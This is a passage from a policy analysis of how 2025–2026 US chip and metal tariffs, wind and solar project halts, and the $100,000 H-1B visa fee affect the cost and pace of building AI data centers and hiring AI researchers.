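The next table corrects both figures, using $1.44 trillion as the value of all the chips.

| Scenario | CSIS estimate at 100% | Recalculated at 100% | Recalculated at 25% |
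|---|---|---|---|
| All chips and products containing them | $1,440 billion | $864 billion | $216 billion |
| Separate chips exempt, products taxed | About 20% less | $691 billion | $173 billion |
| Taiwan exempt | $379 billion | $228 billion | $57 billion |
| Companies that manufacture or invest in the US exempt | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In CSIS's corrected worst case, a 25% tariff would raise data center costs by 8%, about half of CCIA's estimate of 15.6%. CCIA applies the tariff to the full value of a server, including its case, cables and power supply, while CSIS applies it only to the chips inside. CCIA also assumes a higher import share.

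CSIS's original total may still be more accurate than the corrected one. The 60% is an average for all chips used in the United States, including those in cars and appliances, and the share for AI chips is very probably higher. Customs might also charge the duty on the whole server. Servers, storage and networking make up 65.5% of spending in the figures CSIS cites. If 80% of that equipment were imported, a 100% tariff on its full value would cost about $1.41 trillion, which is close to the brief's original total even though the brief's reasoning was wrong.

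The Taiwan scenario is more doubtful even after the correction, because 44.2% could well understate Taiwan's share of data center chips, as CSIS acknowledges. If Taiwan makes nearly all of them, exempting it would remove nearly all of the cost.

CCIA, whose members would pay the tariff, funded the CSIS brief, and CCIA's own June analysis uses CSIS's estimate of how many chips enter the country inside other products. The two forecasts therefore do little to confirm each other. But CSIS found that a tariff with President Trump's proposed exemption for companies investing in US factories would cost data centers almost nothing, which does not help CCIA's case. Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all committed to such investments.

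### Why the American Action Forum's estimate is so much lower

American Action Forum published its estimate soon after the January 2026 tariff began. It treated the tariff as covering all chips and related components, so its figures apply better to phase two than to the narrow tariff that took effect. It estimated US imports of these goods in 2025 at $241 billion. A 25% duty on all of them would be about $60 billion, not far from the $70 billion a year that CCIA calculated in June.

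Nearly all of the difference comes from American Action Forum's next adjustments. What it calls various offsets lowered the cost to $30.8 billion. Trade deals that cap the rate at 15% for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland reduced it to $10.1 billion. American Action Forum also assumed that half of Taiwan's chips would enter free and the rest would pay 10%, and that about 85% of imports from Mexico and Canada would be exempt under the USMCA. It then exempted about 20% to 60% of the remainder because of how buyers use the chips, including in data centers, for a final range of $4.2 billion to $8.3 billion.

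The assumption about Mexico may be wrong. The annex to the January proclamation in the Federal Register adds the 25% duty to whatever rate a free trade agreement sets. A Mexican server with a chip in the taxed range would therefore owe the duty even if it met the USMCA's terms, unless one of the exemptions for particular uses applied. If phase two follows this model without the data center exemption, Mexican servers would lose their protection from the tariff.

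The next table shows how much this matters by putting American Action Forum's terms for Taiwan and Mexico into CCIA's formula. It assumes that all imported equipment comes from those two countries, in proportion to their 2025 server exports to the United States. CSIS puts those exports at $86 billion for Taiwan and $80 billion for Mexico.

| Treatment of imported equipment | Average duty | Increase in data center costs |
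|---|---|---|
| Data center exemption kept | About 0% | About 0% |
| Half of Taiwan's goods free and half at 10%; 85% of Mexico's free | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Same terms for Taiwan; 25% on all of Mexico's | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| 25% on everything | 25% | 15.6% |

A lower rate would also raise costs less. CCIA estimated that a 10% tariff with no exemptions would raise costs by 6.2% and reduce planned investment by about 10%. It estimated that keeping the 25% rate but exempting servers would raise costs by about 4.7%.

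Long and Ostertag, at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, forecast that a 25% tariff would reduce purchases of computing and communications equipment by $12.5 billion in the first year. They counted only the $48.1 billion of chips that the United States imported directly in 2025. CSIS estimates that about 80% of imported chips arrive inside other products, so a forecast based on direct imports misses most of the chips that a tariff on servers would reach.

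The experience of 2025 favors forecasts that allow for exemptions. In August 2025, CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warned that the proposed 100% chip tariff could raise the cost of AI servers by as much as 75%, but the administration never imposed that tariff. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports Waugh's finding that AI-related imports faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods, because about 69% of the AI-related imports were exempt. The 2025 experience may be a poor guide to phase two, though, since the administration is considering whether to remove the most important exemption.

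### Whether the threat slowed investment

The prospect of a tariff can slow construction if it makes lenders cautious. In April 2025, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2025) that the cost of capital would matter more to AI data centers than the price of imported parts. A lender who can't tell whether servers will cost 15% more next year may charge a higher interest rate or delay the loan.

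The clearest reported case came the next month and involved Stargate, the data center venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank. It had held early talks with JPMorgan, Apollo and Brookfield but had no firm commitments. TechRepublic's *$100B Stargate AI Project From OpenAI and SoftBank Stalls*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, linked the delay to economic risks from tariffs. Analysts at TD Cowen expected the tariffs to add 5% to 15% to construction costs. Techzine's *US Stargate project faces difficulties due to trade tariffs* gave other causes too, including fears of a global recession and doubts about profits after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheaper models. Tariffs had added to the recession fears, so the causes are hard to separate. SoftBank still kept 20 to 30 people working on the project.

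In June, CCIA named one cancelled site, a 600-megawatt Stargate project in Abilene that ended in March 2026. It attributed the cancellation to financing strain and used the case to show how fragile such projects are. It did not name any company that had moved a site abroad because of the tariff threat, although an example would have strengthened its argument.

The evidence of early buying is much better. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that exports to the United States surged in early 2025, especially in March, as companies tried to get ahead of the April 2 tariffs. The increase was particularly large for Taiwan and the euro area. According to Apricitas' *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy*, inflation-adjusted computer imports rose by more than 50% in the first quarter. Drug companies stored most of their extra imports, but technology companies mostly installed their computers, and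 investment in computer equipment rose by 21%.

Makers of phones and laptops rushed their shipments in the first half of 2025 and expected little growth in the third quarter, according to a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *AI Demand Stands Out While Consumer Electronics Face Tariff Headwinds*. Demand for AI servers stayed strong, though it should have fallen later in the year if AI companies had only been buying early. For frontier developers, the tariff threat may therefore have brought some computing power forward by a few weeks or months.

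Investment kept growing after the tariff threat became familiar. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported that spending on the buildings, not counting the servers inside, rose 73% in a year. The five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's study spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and he expected them to spend over $800 billion in 2026. Investment might have grown faster without the threat, but any slowdown was too small to stand out against growth of this size.

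The next tariff threat could matter more because companies now borrow more. A lender to a data center that opens in 2028 has to consider that a tariff might begin before the servers arrive. A cloud company with a tight budget might delay such a data center, while Google could probably go ahead.

### The government's case

The administration argues that depending on imports is the greater danger, since the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes far fewer. President Trump warned in his January proclamation that a disruption to foreign supply could strain industry and the military. Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, according to CCIA, so a war or blockade there could delay AI development far more than a 25% tariff. CCIA's model doesn't include the benefit of reducing that risk.

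The administration uses the tariff as a bargaining tool. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said memory chip makers could either "pay a 100% tariff" or "build in America" (Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026)). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Semiconductors* page credits that month's trade deal with Taiwan for a further $100 billion commitment from TSMC. This brought the company's US plans to $265 billion of investment and 12 advanced chip and packaging facilities.

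Some of that money would probably have come anyway. TSMC had committed $65 billion by 2024, when the main incentive was federal subsidies, and the AI boom has since given it good reasons to expand. Congress also raised the tax credit for new chip factories from 25% to 35% in 2025. But the tariff threat very likely affected the size and timing of the later commitments, because TSMC's customers would save billions of dollars if TSMC qualified for better terms.

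AI developers would benefit most if the threat of tariffs led to new American chip factories while data center servers stayed exempt. The policy would cost developers almost nothing and eventually give them a safer supply of chips. But a permanent exemption would weaken the threat, since data centers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. CSIS proposed a five-year exemption for data centers, with tariffs phased in as American factories reach set production levels.

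Actually imposing the tariff would do much less to speed up those factories. CSIS reports that a US chip factory takes more than three years on average from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than one in Taiwan, and that TSMC's chips cost 50% more to make in Arizona. A 25% tariff would not close that cost gap. It could still encourage companies to build in the US, but a factory that entered permitting in early 2027 would probably produce its first chips in 2030, near the end of the period CCIA modeled.

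## Tariffs on metals and power equipment, and the halts to wind and solar projects

The tariff exemptions of 2025 covered a data center's computers but not its steel frame or transformers. Duties on metals and power equipment probably added less than 3% to the cost of a typical AI data center. Lacking a transformer can do far more harm than that added cost, but the transformer shortage began years before these tariffs. The administration also halted wind projects, slowed federal permits for solar and ended tax credits early. Most of the lost electricity would have come from plants opening after 2027.

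### Why the buildings had less protection

The April 2025 exemption for computers left out transformers, switches and batteries, so importers paid the emergency tariffs on them. Many of these goods also contain a lot of metal, which exposed them to the Section 232 tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper. Those tariffs had no exemption for data centers.

The metal tariffs extend to finished goods because a tariff on raw steel alone would be easy to avoid. A foreign factory could build the steel into a transformer and ship that instead, and American steelmakers would still lose the sale. The United States also has many makers of steel, transformers and air conditioners that can ask for protection, but far fewer makers of AI servers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department gave companies two weeks to nominate products for the tariffs. It then extended the tariffs to 407 more product codes, including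 large transformers, air-conditioning machines and wind turbines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Adoption and Procedures of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Inclusions* (2025).

| In force from | Change |
|---|---|
| March 12, 2025 | 25% on steel and aluminum, with no exempt countries |
| June 4, 2025 | 50% on steel and aluminum (25% for the United Kingdom) |
| August 1, 2025 | 50% on semi-finished copper and goods made mostly of copper; refined copper exempt |
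| August 18, 2025 | 407 codes for finished goods added to the steel and aluminum tariffs |
| April 6, 2026 | Lower rates for many finished goods, but on their full value |
| June 8, 2026 | Many air-conditioning machines cut to 15%; steel racks added at 25% |

President Trump signed the proclamation raising steel and aluminum tariffs to 50% on June 3, 2025, though CSIS dates the increase to April. He first imposed the tariffs in 2018, at 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. By 2024, most imports avoided them because the largest suppliers, including Canada and Mexico, had exemptions or quotas. The March 2025 change ended those arrangements, so most of the burden was new.

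The administration credits the tariffs with reviving the metal industries. According to Proclamation 11021, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Federal Register, 2026), steel plants are running at 77.2% of capacity, up from 72.3% in 2017, and aluminum plants at 50.4%, up from 39%. These gains are modest for a period of more than eight years, and the figures don't separate the effects of the 2025 tariff increases from those of the 2018 tariffs.

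### How the duty on finished goods works

Until April 5, 2026, importers of derivative products paid a 50% tariff on the value of the metal and, on the rest of the value, the general tariff for the country the product came from. For a $100 product with $30 of steel, from a country with a 10% general tariff, the importer owed $15 on the steel and $7 on the rest. Global Trade Alert counted about 1,055 product codes under this system, covering $538 billion of imports in 2024.

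Since April 6, the duty has applied to the product's full value, at one of three main rates:

- 50% for raw metal and simple metal goods, including steel beams and columns;
- 25% for many finished goods, including smaller transformers, much power cable and empty switchgear cabinets;
- 15%, including any ordinary duty, for some industrial and grid equipment until the end of 2027, and 25% after that.

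The change lowered duties on goods with a high metal content and raised them on the rest. With a 10% general tariff, the new 25% rate is lower than the old combined duty only if metal makes up more than 37.5% of the product's value. At the new 15% rate, the threshold is 12.5%. According to *U.S. Administration Adjusts Section 232 Tariffs for Steel, Aluminum, and Copper*, by the customs broker Willson International, the 15% rate is meant to accelerate the country's "massive industrial base buildout". The administration evidently recognized that the older duties were making that buildout more expensive.

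The president also exempted hundreds of products containing little metal from the metal tariffs, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*. The annexes in the Federal Register list computer parts, parts for chipmaking machines and metal furniture among them. In June the president added steel racks to the tariffs at 25%. Fritz (2026) calculated in *The June 2026 Section 232 metals update* that this raised duties by $0.9 billion a year. Customs officers might classify some empty server racks as steel racks.

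The April annexes cover empty switchgear cabinets, air-conditioning machines and generators with spark-ignition engines, the type that can burn natural gas. CSIS was therefore only partly right when it concluded that the April list left out switchgear, cooling systems, backup diesel generators and the battery systems that carry a site through short power cuts. Importers can still owe the forced-labor tariffs of July 2026 on goods outside the metal tariffs, as described in Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026).

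The tariffs could be extended to more equipment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned a process for applying the copper tariffs to more finished goods (Hawkins, *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs*, 2026). The next month it proposed adding 14 product groups, including certain electrical cables and heat-exchanger parts, mostly at 25% (Shapiro, *Commerce May Expand Section 232 to Additional Products*, 2026).

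### One transformer and one air conditioner

Suppose a developer buys a $5 million oil-filled transformer for its substation, and $1.5 million of that value is steel. The next table shows the duty at different times on a transformer from Germany and on one from Mexico that qualifies under the USMCA. It assumes no ordinary duty, no refund of the emergency tariffs, and no general tariff on top of the Section 232 duty after April 2026.

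| Arrival | From Germany | From Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $0 | $0 |
| July 2025 | $500,000 | $0 |
| September 2025 | $1,275,000 | $750,000 |
| March 2026 | $1,100,000 | $750,000 |
| December 2026 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| January 2028 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |

The German transformer was most expensive in late 2025, when the US charged a 50% tariff on its steel and the 15% emergency tariff for European Union goods on the rest. The Mexican one lost its duty-free entry in August 2025 because the USMCA does not exempt goods from this Section 232 tariff. Hammond Power Solutions, a Canadian manufacturer, warned customers that the tariffs now applied to several kinds of transformer that had been exempt under the agreement.

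The 15% rate applies only to oil-filled transformers that can handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes of power and to dry ones that can handle more than 500 (White House's *Annex III* (2026)). A large site also needs dozens of smaller transformers close to the computer halls. The rate is 25% for oil-filled units below 10,000 kilovolt-amperes and for dry ones between 1 and 500 (White House's *Annex I-B* (2026)).

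These rules protect American transformer factories less than the rates suggest. Transformer cores need a special silicon steel, and imports of it face the 50% tariff (Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*). A US factory that imported all $1.5 million of the steel for the transformer in the example would owe $750,000, the same amount its foreign competitor pays on the finished product.

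The importer of a $100,000 Canadian air conditioner that has its own refrigerating unit, contains $40,000 of steel and qualifies under USMCA would have owed no tariff in July 2025. The tariff rose to $20,000 on August 18 and $25,000 on April 6, 2026, then fell to $15,000 on June 8. The official list for the June cut includes a general category of air-conditioning machines that isn't limited to homes, though Fritz describes the cut as covering residential equipment. Machines without a refrigerating unit, such as those that cool computer halls with chilled water from a central plant, still face a 25% tariff.

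The Canadian machine became much more expensive on October 30, 2026, when the president added air-conditioning units to a list of Canadian goods subject to duties under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, a law against countries that discriminate against US commerce. These duties are added to Section 232 tariffs and apply regardless of USMCA status, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). If the rate for air conditioners is the 50% that had applied to Canadian plywood, the total is $65,000. A developer could avoid most of this by buying from another country, if a supplier there had machines available.

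### The effect on a whole data center

CSIS estimates that a data center's building, power and cooling cost about $10 million per megawatt, and that computing equipment makes up 65.5% of total capital cost. The $10 million is therefore the other 34.5%, which implies a total of about $29 million per megawatt, or $2.9 billion for a 100-megawatt site.

Duties can apply to only part of the $10 million. Suppose half goes to labor, land and design, and the other $5 million buys equipment and materials, half of them imported. That import share seems reasonable given that the United States imports about 26% of its steel and half its aluminum, and that American-made cooling systems typically have 30–60% imported content, according to CSIS. The table shows the effect of several duties under these assumptions.

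| Assumption | Added cost per megawatt | Increase in building, power and cooling | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% duty on the imported half | $0.5 million | 5% | 1.7% |
| Same duty, and US suppliers raise prices 10% | $0.75 million | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 25% on all equipment and materials | $1.25 million | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| 50% on all equipment and materials | $2.5 million | 25% | 8.6% |

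The second row is probably closest to what developers faced in 2026. The last row is far too high because it would require a 50% tariff on every cable, pump and transformer, including those made in the United States. Even that would raise the total by only about half the 15.6% that CCIA forecast for a broad chip tariff. If a company with a fixed budget bought 2.6% less computing power, it would make up the difference in about six days at the usual fivefold yearly growth.

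Buildings and power could make up a larger share at a site that generates its own electricity, because the $10 million may not include a power plant. But the metal tariffs add little to the price of the largest gas turbines, because those above 5 megawatts are on neither the steel nor the aluminum list.

### Why a late transformer matters more than an expensive one

On these figures, a 100-megawatt site holds about $1.9 billion of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar of servers costs about 24 cents a year, so leaving all the site's servers idle would cost about $1.25 million a day. The $750,000 duty on the transformer equals the cost of about 14 hours of idleness. A three-month wait would cost $114 million.

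A well-organized company would lose less than that comparison suggests, because it would delay its server deliveries or send the servers to another site, but it would still have less computing power than it planned. Three months is far longer than the six-day setback from higher prices, so whether tariffs lengthened the wait for equipment matters more than how much they raised its price.

Most of the increase in transformer waiting times came before the tariffs. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, around when the tariffs began, it put the wait for power transformers at 128 weeks. The samples may differ, but these figures suggest that tariffs were not the main cause. The 2025 survey came too early to capture the August tariff on large transformers.

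In August 2025, Wood Mackenzie estimated that power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, with the sharpest increases in 2021 and 2022, before the 2025 tariffs. It expected supply to fall 30% short of demand that year, with imports providing about 80% of the supply. Utilities were replacing old equipment while new factories, power plants and data centers all needed connections. CSIS found that the metal tariffs did not cover assembled switchgear, so demand explains the shortages of both transformers and switchgear much better than tariffs do.

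Tariffs can make an existing shortage of power equipment worse. A foreign manufacturer with a full order book may serve buyers in Europe or the Gulf first if Americans resist paying the duty. An American factory may also put off expanding if it doesn't know what steel will cost. The tariffs give some manufacturers a reason to build in the United States, but a new transformer factory takes years to build and staff.

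Restrictions on who may supply the equipment pose a more direct risk, because a ban could force a utility to start again with another supplier, whereas a utility can pay a 15% duty and keep its place in a supplier's queue. President Trump later signed an order limiting imports of equipment for the electricity grid. Attorneys quoted by Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expected that compliance could make projects slower and more expensive to build. In February 2026, the administration was also preparing a Section 232 investigation of grid equipment (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eyes New Trade Probes to Revive Tariffs After Court Defeat* (2026)), which could lead to a separate tariff.

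### Stop-work orders and wind permits

On January 20, 2025, President Trump closed federal waters to new wind leases and told agencies to stop approving new wind projects on land and at sea. New York and other states sued. On December 8, Judge Patti Saris of the federal court in Massachusetts struck down the halt on approvals because the agencies had not given a reasoned explanation for it.

The Interior Department also stopped projects that already had permits. It halted Empire Wind, off New York, in April and let work resume a month later. In August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete, and a judge allowed work to restart in September. On December 22 the department suspended all five large offshore projects then under construction, citing national security risks, including radar interference.

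| Project | Capacity (megawatts) | Stopped in 2025 | Court let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind (Rhode Island and Connecticut) | 704 | August 22 | September 22, 2025 |
| | | December 22 | January 12, 2026 |
| Empire Wind 1 (New York) | 810 | April 16 | None needed; department lifted the order May 19 |
| | | December 22 | January 15, 2026 |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | About 2,600 | December 22 | January 16, 2026 |
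| Vineyard Wind 1 (Massachusetts) | 806 | December 22 | January 27, 2026 |
| Sunrise Wind (New York) | 924 | December 22 | February 2, 2026 |

The December order affected about 5.8 gigawatts of capacity, but each project won a preliminary injunction within six weeks. The Virginia project matters most for AI because it supplies Dominion Energy, the main utility for Northern Virginia's data centers. Offshore wind farms average perhaps 40% of their maximum output, so this one should provide about a gigawatt. The 25-day stop delayed that supply slightly. The larger loss is probably the projects that companies never started, since few lenders will finance a wind farm that the government might stop when it is nearly finished.

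In October 2026 the administration closed its Section 232 investigation of wind turbine imports without imposing a new tariff, even though the Commerce Department had found a security risk, according to Newsroom America. Importers still pay a 25% tariff on complete wind turbines under the metal tariffs.

### Solar permits and tax credits

In July 2025 the Interior Department required its secretary's office to review nearly every decision on wind and solar projects. Most solar farms are on private land, but many still need some federal action, such as a wildlife consultation or permission for a road across public land. The department also favored energy sources that produce more electricity per acre, which put solar and wind at a disadvantage. In October it cancelled its joint environmental review of Esmeralda 7, a group of solar projects in Nevada with a planned capacity of 6.2 gigawatts.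 The developers could reapply separately, so the cancellation delayed the projects and possibly ended them.

Congress made the change with the largest long-term effect in the tax law of July 4, 2025. The law ended the main federal credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they begin operating by the end of 2027. Under the 2022 law, projects starting as late as 2033 could have received the full credit, which for solar typically covers 30% of the investment. The Treasury then made the deadline harder to meet by requiring physical work on most projects. Previously, a developer could qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost.

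The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in July 2025 that the law would cut the clean generating capacity built through 2035 by more than half. Energy Innovation, a think tank that favors clean energy, put the loss at more than 300 gigawatts by 2035. Because sun and wind vary, that capacity might average as much as 90 gigawatts of output. Both estimates depend on assumptions about demand and gas prices, and utilities would replace some of the lost electricity from other sources.

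Little of that loss had appeared by 2026. A developer who starts construction before the deadline generally has four years to finish, so the law encouraged many to start early. In February 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expected developers to add a record 43 gigawatts of solar that year. The tax law therefore had little effect on the power available to frontier data centers opening in 2026 and 2027, but the grid could have less spare power for those planned for 2029 or 2030.

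### The case for gas, coal and nuclear power

The administration argues that AI needs power at all hours. In a July 2025 order against subsidies for wind and solar power, President Trump called both sources unreliable and dependent on foreign supply chains. His order to speed up data center permits, signed the same month, covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment but does not name wind or solar.

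Data centers run day and night, but a 100-megawatt solar farm averages only about 25 megawatts and produces nothing after dark, so it could not run a training cluster without storage or a grid connection. Keeping old coal plants open provides power sooner than building anything new. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a roughly 1.4-gigawatt coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned closure, and it has renewed such orders since.

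These advantages are a reason to build more gas and nuclear plants, not to block wind and solar. Solar power lets a utility burn less gas during the day, and batteries can store some of that power for the evening. Gas and nuclear plants also take longer to build. A new reactor would probably take at least as long as the six-year wait for a gas turbine, while a solar farm that has its permits and grid connection can often open within two years. A company that needs more electricity in 2028 and has no turbine on order would lose one of its few remaining options if federal reviews held up a nearby solar project.

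## The $100,000 H-1B fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 each for many new H-1B visas, which had usually cost a few thousand dollars in government fees. Frontier AI companies could afford the charge and often had legal ways to avoid it. Only 85 employers had paid by mid-February 2026, and courts have blocked the fee since July. The fee probably did little to slow the leading labs, but it made hiring from abroad much harder for startups and universities.

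### Who had to pay

An employer sponsors a worker for an H-1B visa, which usually lasts three years and can be renewed once. Congress allows most private employers 85,000 new visas a year and reserves 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Employers have reached this cap every year for more than two decades, according to NFAP's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025). They register candidates in March, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery, and the winners can start work on October 1. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the cap and can petition for workers all year.

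The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) described the fee as a one-time payment for any new petition filed after 12:01 a.m. on September 21, 2025. Renewals and existing visas were exempt. Employers still didn't know whether they would have to pay it for foreign students graduating from American universities. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of the administration's immigration actions, USCIS clarified on October 20 that the fee applied to candidates who were outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa. People already in the country could switch to H-1B status without paying it if USCIS approved the switch.

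The proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, company or industry in the national interest. An exemption for AI would have spared frontier labs the fee. But USCIS said exceptions would be "extraordinarily rare" and would require, among other things, that no American worker was available. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Startups Seek Solutions to Avoid Trump's $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025) reported that startup groups asked for relief anyway.

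In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, proposed a second fee in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*. The fee would be $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the cap, wherever the worker lives. The table compares the two fees, treating each separately.

| Hire | $100,000 fee of 2025 | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| A lab recruits a researcher living in Zurich through the lottery | Yes | Yes |
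| A startup hires a new graduate who is in the US on a student visa | No | Yes |
| A lab hires an engineer who already has an H-1B at Google | No | No |
| A lab hires a professor who has an H-1B through a university | No | Yes |
| A university recruits a professor living in Berlin | Yes | No |
| A company renews an employee's visa | No | No |

A professor who left a university for a company's AI lab would trigger the proposed fee, because people who make that move usually have to enter the H-1B lottery for the first time. The proposal could therefore affect AI companies more than the original fee did, since they recruit many people from American universities. Mullick (2026), in *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions*, also noted that the fee could apply to foreign graduates already in the country.

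DHS presents the new charge as a way to recover the costs of running the immigration system, which gives it a different legal basis from a restriction on entry. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, it would raise about $8.8 billion a year. DHS itself estimates that it would seriously harm 76% of small businesses (Osmonbekov 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*). The public had 30 days to comment, and DHS does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

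### The court cases

Three groups of plaintiffs sued over the original fee, and the first two judges to rule disagreed with each other. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued in Washington, D.C., where Judge Beryl Howell upheld the fee on December 23, 2025. Immigration law lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners if he finds that letting them in would harm US interests. Howell held that this power covered the fee, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen, and the plaintiffs appealed.

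Twenty states sued in Boston. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was a tax and that Congress had never authorized the president to impose it. He also found that the agencies had wrongly skipped the usual public comment period and acted arbitrarily. His order cancelled the policy itself, so it applied nationwide, not only in the states that sued. The Supreme Court had struck down the emergency tariffs on similar grounds in February, between the two decisions. A third case, from a group that includes labor unions, religious organizations and a health care business, was still pending in San Francisco in June.

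Sorokin paused his order four days later so that the government could ask the First Circuit, the appeals court for Boston, for a longer pause. The court refused on July 24 (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

| Period | Could USCIS charge the fee? |
|---|---|
| September 21, 2025, to June 8, 2026 | Yes |
| June 8 to June 12, 2026 | No |
| June 12 to July 24, 2026 | Yes |
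| Since July 24, 2026 | No |

The fee was therefore in force for about ten months, including nearly all of the 90-day period, starting April 1, when winners of the 2026 lottery had to file. DHS then confirmed that it had stopped collecting the fee but was considering further legal action, according to Foster LLP's *Update* (2026). The Boston ruling did not settle whether employers who had already paid would get refunds.

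On September 18, 2026, three days before the fee was due to expire, President Trump extended it to September 21, 2027. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the Boston ruling still barred collection. According to VisaServe's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* (2026), the First Circuit's July decision settled only whether the government could charge the fee during its appeal, not whether the fee is legal. No later ruling appears to have changed this, so an employer filing in early December 2026 almost certainly doesn't owe the fee. The extension would let the government start charging it again if it wins.

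### How many employers paid

The government told a court in March 2026 that 85 employers had paid the fee by February 15, according to Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. If each paid once, the total was $8.5 million. But most private employers had no new petitions to file in those months because they had filled that year's cap before the fee began. The count also excludes petitions for the 2026 lottery winners, which employers began filing in April.

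A much-quoted comparison in Munis (2026), *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, published in Fortune, seems to show AI companies paying the fee readily. Munis counted certified labor condition applications in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Labor Department must certify this form before an employer can petition for an H-1B worker.

| Company | Change in certified applications, first quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 |
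|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than tripled |
| Anthropic | From about 10 to nearly 60 |
| Nvidia | Up 19%, to about 765 |
| Meta, Apple | Small declines |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Steep declines |

The count of filings includes promotions and transfers from other employers, neither of which normally carried the fee, so it can't support Munis's conclusion that the frontier companies had increased their filings "even at $100,000 a head". Anthropic could have produced its whole increase by hiring 50 engineers away from Google and Meta, without paying the fee. The timing makes it even less likely that many of these forms led to payments. An employer can't submit the form more than six months before the job starts, and lottery winners can't start until October, so most of the forms for new winners would have come after the first quarter.

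OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding quickly, while Amazon and Microsoft had announced large layoffs, so some of the difference between the companies would have appeared without the fee. Google fits poorly into a division between AI labs that hired and older technology companies that held back, because it develops some of the leading models. Its filings cover advertising and cloud staff as well as AI researchers, so the decline does not show whether its AI work lost people.

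PitchBook, a financial news and data company, examined the 30 most valuable US startups and found that some of them were hiring more H-1B workers than before the fee, and that the gap between the best-funded startups and the rest had widened (Bodley, 2026, *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring*). Employment experts attributed the increase to competition for AI talent. PitchBook also used federal employment data, and if the data came from the same Labor Department forms, its count has the same limits as Fortune's. The count does show that the fee did not stop the richest startups from employing foreign workers.

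### Other ways to hire

Companies also applied for other visas or hired people who already had H-1Bs, Munis reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, is especially useful to AI labs because it has no cap or lottery. An applicant needs either a major international award or evidence in at least three of eight categories, including published research, judging other people's work and high pay. A researcher with well-known papers and a large offer from OpenAI could probably qualify, though a good engineer two years out of college often couldn't.

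Large companies can also use the L-1 visa, which lets them transfer managers and staff with specialized knowledge who have worked for them abroad for at least a year. A lab with a London office could hire a researcher there and move her to California after a year. The lab would lose little, because she would be working on its models from her first day. A ten-person startup rarely has a foreign office. Canadians, Mexicans and Australians have separate work visas under agreements with the US, but Indian and Chinese citizens, who receive most H-1B visas, do not.

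### The smaller lottery of 2026

Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the March 2026 lottery, 38.5% fewer than the 343,981 submitted a year earlier. The drop is the clearest sign that employers changed their behavior, but the fee was not the only cause.

The administration also changed the lottery at the same time. Under a rule in force since February 27, 2026, a candidate gets between one and four entries, depending on which of the Labor Department's four wage levels for the occupation and area the job offer meets, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. When DHS proposed the rule, it estimated about a 15% chance of selection at the lowest level and 61% at the highest. Many employers offering low wages may have decided that registering was no longer worthwhile, whether or not they would have owed the $100,000.

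Registrations had also been falling before either change. Employers entered about 442,000 people in the lottery two years earlier, and roughly a fifth fewer the next year. By then USCIS had raised the registration fee from $10 to $215, which discouraged speculative entries. A weaker market for junior programmers could have reduced demand further.

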